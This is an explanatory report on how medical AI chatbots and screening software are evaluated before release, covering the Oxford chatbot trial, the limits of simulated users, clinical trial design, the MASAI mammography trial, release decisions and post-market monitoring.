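In a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford, Andrew Bean and colleagues tested chatbots with 1,298 members of the UK public. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* reports that doctors helped to write ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what they would do, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use anything else, such as a search engine.

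| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the scenarios | 94.9% | – |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either conditions or actions. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) gives the figures for conditions, and Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* gives the figure for actions.

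The models clearly had the knowledge, so most of it must have been lost in the conversation. Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that participants often didn't know what the model needed to be told. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two participants who told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One described suddenly having the worst headache ever, and GPT-4o correctly told them to get immediate help. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room. It should have asked how quickly the pain had started.

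The participants described symptoms from written scenarios rather than their own. Someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might be too unwell to type much. This limits what the study can show about patients, but it matters less for the comparison between groups, because the control group worked from the same scenarios.

A more serious objection is that the models are old. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and newer models are better at asking questions. PatientAgentBench supports this to some extent, since the best recent models passed its triage evaluation more than twice as often as the weakest. OpenAI also says that when it reran the test of ChatGPT Health's triage advice, the model asked for more information in most of the worrying cases. But these results came from simulated patients and written cases, the kind of evidence that the Oxford study calls into question. More medical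 knowledge alone would hardly help, because the old models already identified 94.9% of the conditions. A newer model would have to be better at drawing out the facts and getting its advice across, and repeating the trial with current models would test that directly.

In a more recent study, 98 real patients at a Boston clinic talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment, and its suggested diagnoses included the confirmed one in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Doctors watched every chat and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study is encouraging evidence that patients can give a chatbot a usable history,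 but it doesn't answer the Oxford question, because it had no comparison group and every patient was about to see a doctor anyway.

### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

The direct comparisons of simulated and real users come from customer service, where mistakes do little harm. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in very similar styles, and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. As a result, the tools succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more favourable feedback.

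*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made tools look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. A developer therefore can't correct for the error by subtracting a few points from every score. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English. Medical conversations may differ from the shopping conversations in the study, but frightened people are probably no easier to imitate than customers returning a purchase.

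Experts' impressions are weak evidence that simulated conversations are realistic. Clinicians rated the conversations in PatientAgentBench 4.78 out of 5 for realism on average, although over half of its simulated patients were designed to be cooperative. Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians may be comparing simulated chats with therapy sessions, whereas people are usually much more direct with a chatbot.

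Checking whether simulated users follow their instructions is more informative. Bentley and colleagues told theirs to discuss suicidal thoughts with low, moderate or high openness. Clinicians who read the conversations chose the intended level only 36.5% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. Simulated users who are supposed to be guarded may therefore be fairly open, which would leave the hardest cases out of the test. Simulated users can also give inconsistent facts. Shi and colleagues' first simulated patient invented and revised its medical history during the interview. They gave the next version a fixed bank of about 200 memories, and the patients then stuck to their histories on 18 of 20 points.

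The best check is to give real and simulated users the same scenarios and compare what happens. The maternity team could use its usability sessions for a first look and count a few things in both sets of conversations:

- how many of the important symptoms appear in the first message
- how long the messages are, and how many contain mistakes
- how often users play symptoms down, change the subject or stop replying
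- how often the assistant ends with the right instruction

The last count matters most, and measuring it requires more participants than a usability test does. Suppose the assistant gives the right instruction in 92% of 600 simulated conversations but in only 80% of 100 conversations with people. The gap is 12 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 20, so the simulated conversations are too easy. The team can make the simulated users vaguer and more stubborn, then repeat the comparison with new participants.

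Until the gap closes, the simulated score can't count towards the 85% pass mark. The simulations are still worth running because they can expose dangerous replies before anyone depends on the assistant. If the assistant withdraws a warning after a message that a real user might send, that is a fault even if a simulated user wrote the message. But a run with no faults could just mean that the simulated users didn't test the assistant hard enough. The team would also have to compare simulated and real users separately in Spanish, since a model that imitates English speakers well may be much worse at imitating Spanish speakers.

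## Clinical studies and the decision to release

A participant in a usability session can say that she would go to hospital, but she doesn't have to find a babysitter at midnight, as she might in real life. To learn what users actually do, the maternity team has to give the assistant to women who may act on its advice, which also exposes them to its mistakes.

### When a tool needs a study that affects care

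A tool needs a clinical study if its purpose statement promises something that depends on how people use the output, such as a shorter time to diagnosis. A claim that the tool marks abnormalities on X-rays doesn't depend on this, so tests on stored images plus a silent trial can support it. The case for a clinical study is also strong when the tool replaces a human check, or when a mistake could kill someone before anybody noticed it.

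The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA for examples of when a silent trial would be enough. It might be enough for a tool that drafts letters for a doctor to check, but because a silent trial hides the drafts from doctors, it can't measure how carefully they would read them.

The cheapest design is a *supervised pilot*, in which a small number of patients use the tool while clinicians watch and can step in. The Boston clinic study of Google's chatbot, described in the previous section, was one. Doctors did not have to stop any of the 98 chats, but by the rule of three the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%. They corrected or added to as many as six chats (6%, with a confidence interval of about 3% to 13%).

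Those results justify a larger study with doctors still watching, but not removing the doctors, who may have prevented harm in the chats they corrected. People who can wait up to five days for an appointment are also unlikely to be having an emergency.

A *before-and-after comparison* compares patients' outcomes from before and after the tool was introduced. It is fairly cheap and everyone gets the tool, but other changes over the same period can also affect outcomes. Suppose 60% of women with pre-eclampsia reached hospital within six hours of their first symptom last year, and 70% do so with the assistant. If the clinics also hired two more midwives that spring, nobody can tell whether the midwives or the assistant made the difference. The two percentages may also measure different things, because the assistant records when a woman first mentioned a symptom and the old records may not.

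A *randomised trial* solves this by assigning the tool to users at random. It is the right choice when the claimed benefit is modest or when a hospital will rely on the claim to change staffing, but it needs many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, the maternity team would need about 360 emergencies in each group. If one user in 20 has an emergency during pregnancy, the trial would need more than 14,000 users.

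Sometimes the team has to randomise whole clinics, because an assistant that frees up the phone line also helps women who don't use it. Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so the trial has to be larger still. With 50 emergencies per clinic and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, it would need about twice as many emergencies as a trial that randomises individual women. If every clinic is going to adopt the tool anyway, a cheaper option is to have them start using it in random order.

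### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest recent example of a randomised trial is MASAI, which ran in a Swedish breast screening programme. Recruitment lasted from April 2021 to December 2022, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

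Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomised 105,934 women and excluded 19 from the analysis, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The table combines these results with the trial's earlier analyses.

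| Aim | Endpoint | With AI | Two radiologists | Aim met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find more cancers | Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Leave no more cancers to appear later | Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Yes, but a reduction is unproven |
| Catch a larger share of cancers | Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes (p = 0.031) |
| Raise no more false alarms | Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | Yes |
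| Reduce radiologists' reading | Reading workload | 44% lower | – | Yes |

The main endpoint in MASAI was *interval cancers*, which appear between screenings. Some are cancers that radiologists missed, and others are new and fast-growing. MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, so the researchers set a limit in advance on how much worse the AI group could do, and the confidence interval stayed within that limit. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which gives a rough 95% interval for the difference of 35% fewer to 18% more. Reports of a "12% reduction" therefore accurately describe the trial's result, but chance could easily explain the difference. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers, but that figure comes from a subset of the same cases, so it is unlikely to be more certain.

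The rise in detection is more certain. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the interim analysis of 80,033 women, in which the detection rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). When all participants were included, detection was 29% higher, with a rough interval of 9% to 50%.

Higher sensitivity sounds like a separate achievement, but it follows from the first two rows:

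sensitivity ≈ found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers) = 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%.

Sensitivity would still have risen to about 78% if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, because it also rises when screening finds more cancers, including those that grow too slowly ever to harm the patient. Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The rest might have been found at the next screening, or might never have mattered. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and considers this a sign of real benefit. That interpretation is probably right, but results from later screening rounds would be better evidence.

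The fall in workload is the least surprising result, because the design removed the second reader for most women. A 44% cut means about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two. In the US, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so removing the second reader would not reduce a clinic's workload.

The panel also cites two non-randomised studies, in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. In the first, false positives fell by 32%, an improvement not seen in MASAI. Differences in the tools and programmes could explain this, but so could differences between the groups of women being compared.

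MASAI supports one way of using the software. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another, in which two radiologists read every mammogram and the AI adds an independent third opinion. A hospital that used the AI this way would have no reason to expect its radiologists to read less, and would need other evidence about false alarms.

### The release table

Before anyone decides on release, the team should put each claim next to its criterion, the evidence and whatever is still unknown. The maternity team's table might look like this, with invented results:

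| Claim | Criterion | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises emergencies in English | Sensitivity above 85% | 573 of 630 written cases (interval 88–93%): met | Clinicians wrote the cases |
| Recognises emergencies in Spanish | The same | 548 of 630 (84–89%): not met | Cause of the extra misses |
| Gives the right instruction when people describe a case themselves | At least 85% | 80 of 100 conversations (71–87%): not met | Whether better follow-up questions would help |
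| Keeps its warning when users play symptoms down | At least 95% of conversations | 198 of 200 (96% to nearly 100%): met | The users were simulated |
| Rarely sends minor cases to hospital | No more than 15% | 41 of 400 (8–14%): met | Possibly 1,000 needless trips a year; hospitals have not agreed to them |
| Gets women to hospital sooner | Better than the phone line alone | None | Needs a study with real users |

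The tool meets three of the six criteria, but the release decision shouldn't depend on that count. The third row matters most because it comes closest to real use, and good results elsewhere can't make up for a poor result there. There is no evidence for the last row, so the company can't advertise that benefit even if it releases the tool.

### Who signs

Someone senior at the developer first signs to confirm that the tested version met its criteria. The regulator then authorises the tool where the law requires it, and finally the hospital approves it.

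*Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* (Cairns, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large hospital trust in Leeds, England, decides which tools to approve. Its radiology AI board includes radiologists, radiographers, scientists, doctors from other departments, managers, and IT and governance staff. It works with a group of ten patients and members of the public. The board scores products to decide which deserve closer evaluation, then tests them in a "sandbox" that can't affect clinical systems.

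The hospital has good reason not to rely on certificates. Cairns and colleagues cite a study of 100 AI tools with European certification, of which 64 had no peer-reviewed evidence and only 18 had shown a clinical impact. But the board has not settled its performance thresholds. Until it does, two products with the same results could get different decisions depending on who attends the meeting. Cairns and colleagues didn't measure whether the patient group changed any decision.

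A smaller practice can start with the American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), written for physicians without technical training. Its warning signs include a vague intended use, no stated exclusions, the word "validated" with no explanation of how, and a claim of "no notable biases" without results for subgroups. The guide leaves each practice to decide how much risk is acceptable.

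At least one person who signs off on the release should have had no part in building or buying the tool, and should have the authority to refuse. The hospital should also name who can switch the tool off at any hour.

### Independent reviewers and their clients

Outside reviewers can check the work only if they have the exact version to be released, the purpose statement, the dated test plan, the individual outputs and every earlier attempt. For a generative tool, they also need the instructions and safety filters that the developer added to the model. Developers are often reluctant to share these because competitors could copy them.

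CHAI certifies private companies that do such testing. *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook v.1* (Hill, 2025) requires testers to disclose conflicts of interest and keep a record that others can audit, including the algorithm, the datasets and the results. It prohibits payments tied to a particular outcome, selective reporting, and withholding data that could count against a tool. A first violation brings a written warning, a second brings three months off the list, and a third brings removal, with a chance to return after a year.

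These rules are sensible, but they leave a lot of control with the client who engages the tester, which will often be the developer. The performance report has to follow parameters that the developer has approved. The results stay confidential, even from CHAI, unless the client agrees in writing to share them, and publication in CHAI's registry is optional. A developer can therefore withhold a bad report, hire another tester and publish the better result, even though testers can't omit bad results from their reports.

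The simplest remedy is to register each test publicly before it starts, so outsiders can see when a result is missing. It would also help if buyers paid for the tests, perhaps through a shared fund. Buyers have biases too, since a hospital that has already announced a tool won't welcome a bad report. But they lose more than the developer does if a bad tool passes.

### Release, restrict, narrow or refuse

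The maternity team can't release the assistant as planned, because it failed two criteria that concern missed emergencies. The team could *narrow the stated purpose* to English. That would remove the second row but not the third, and it would exclude the women who may find the clinic's phone line hardest to use.

A developer who narrows a tool's purpose after seeing the results also needs to test it again on new cases. If the developer tests the tool on seven symptoms and keeps the five with the best scores, some of those scores will be high partly by luck, and the tool will probably do slightly worse on new cases.

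*Restricting* the release means keeping the tool's purpose but limiting where or how people use it. The team could run a supervised daytime pilot at two clinics. If the assistant's advice is "go to hospital now", the user gets it at once. A bilingual nurse has ten minutes to approve or change anything less urgent. The nurse can then catch the most dangerous error, advice that isn't urgent enough, without delaying correct warnings. The pilot is research on an unauthorised device, so an ethics board has to review it and the users have to consent.

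The team should refuse release if the assistant keeps failing after repairs, or if nurses have to correct so many messages that answering the phone would be quicker. Refusing is easier if the team has written down the conditions for it beforehand, because by this stage the company may have spent years on the product and there will always be another repair to try.

### Accepting more uncertainty in return for monitoring

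The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about generative devices if developers monitor them more closely after release. Arnold & Porter lists three forms of monitoring: repeating the benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declining performance.

At an FDA meeting in November 2024, Innolitics proposed that the agency accept less evidence before release in return for automated checks that run every night. The firm argues that a study before release covers one version of the software and one group of patients, months before launch, and that its cost can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. It also argues that monitoring continues as the product changes and can catch failures that nobody could have predicted.

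Innolitics' clients would benefit from a lighter review, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Delay is also bad for women who have nobody to ask at night.

The weakness of monitoring is that it reveals low sensitivity only after the assistant has missed real emergencies. Suppose the assistant's true sensitivity is 80%, below its 85% mark, and the clinics see 100 emergencies a year. The confidence interval would not fall entirely below 85% until the clinics had seen about 200 emergencies, which would take two years, and the assistant would have missed 40 of them. A national service with 100 emergencies a day would find the fault in two days, but the assistant would still have missed 40. The team can find the same fault before release by using written cases, without harming anyone. Monitoring also depends on someone finding the misses, and a woman who stayed at home because the assistant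 told her to may never appear in the clinic's records.

It is also uncertain whether developers would do the monitoring expected of them after release. MedTech Dive reports that when the FDA earlier asked how to monitor AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, while device companies opposed new requirements. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already lets developers use data collected after release to settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option. She adds that stronger controls after release may require new legal powers.

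Collecting evidence after release instead of before makes sense for questions that only real use can answer, such as whether women follow the advice, and for tools whose mistakes are minor and easy to reverse. It makes little sense for dangerous failures that a developer could test for beforehand. Where the FDA accepts this arrangement, the authorisation should specify who pays for the monitoring, how many conversations clinicians will read, and which result will require the tool's withdrawal from the market.

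### Changes that void the evaluation

An evaluation applies to a particular version of a tool, used by particular people for a particular purpose. Changing any of these can make some or all of the evidence out of date.

| Change | Evidence affected | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New underlying model | All results about the tool's answers | Every test, with some new cases |
| New instructions, documents or safety filter | Possibly the same results | All emergency cases, and tests related to the change |
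| New users, such as teenagers or speakers of another language | None for existing users, but none covers the new ones | Tests with the new group |
| New hospital or equipment | Local accuracy and number of false alarms | Local validation, then a silent trial |
| New purpose, such as advice on medicines | Nearly everything | The whole evaluation, starting with the purpose statement |

A trial's results may not hold for a later version of the tool, even an improved one. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The new version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). In a programme like Sweden's, two radiologists would therefore read more of the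 mammograms with cancer. This is encouraging, but no radiologist acted on these scores, so the comparison can't show that MASAI's results hold for version 2.1.

When comparing versions, the team should look at individual cases as well as totals. Suppose a new model catches 581 of the 630 English emergencies, eight more than the old one. It might have fixed 20 misses and introduced 12 new ones. Clinicians should read those 12, because a new model that misses heavy bleeding the old one caught is worse, even with a higher score.

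A tool can also get worse even if nobody changes it. Cairns and colleagues list new imaging settings, seasonal illness and a different mix of patients as causes. Retraining the model may solve the problem, but they note that any substantial change needs new approval.

### Change plans agreed in advance

In the US, a developer can avoid some repeat reviews with a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the changes the developer expects to make, how it will test each one, and the results the new version must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the developer can make those changes without a new application. Innolitics compares this to developing software against pre-approved tests.

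The maternity team's plan might cover a move to a newer model from the same supplier. The new version would have to meet every original pass mark, in tests that include cases the developers have never seen, and miss no emergency involving heavy bleeding. The clinics would get 30 days' notice. If the new version failed, the old one would stay in use. The plan shouldn't cover teenagers or advice on medicines, because the team has no tests for either.

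Such plans work best when the developer controls the changes. A company that rents its language model may not know when the supplier has altered it. Innolitics advises developers to negotiate a fixed version and advance notice of updates, and has suggested repeating a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. The contract should also specify how long the old version will remain available. If the supplier withdraws it before the new one has passed testing, the team will have to take the assistant offline.
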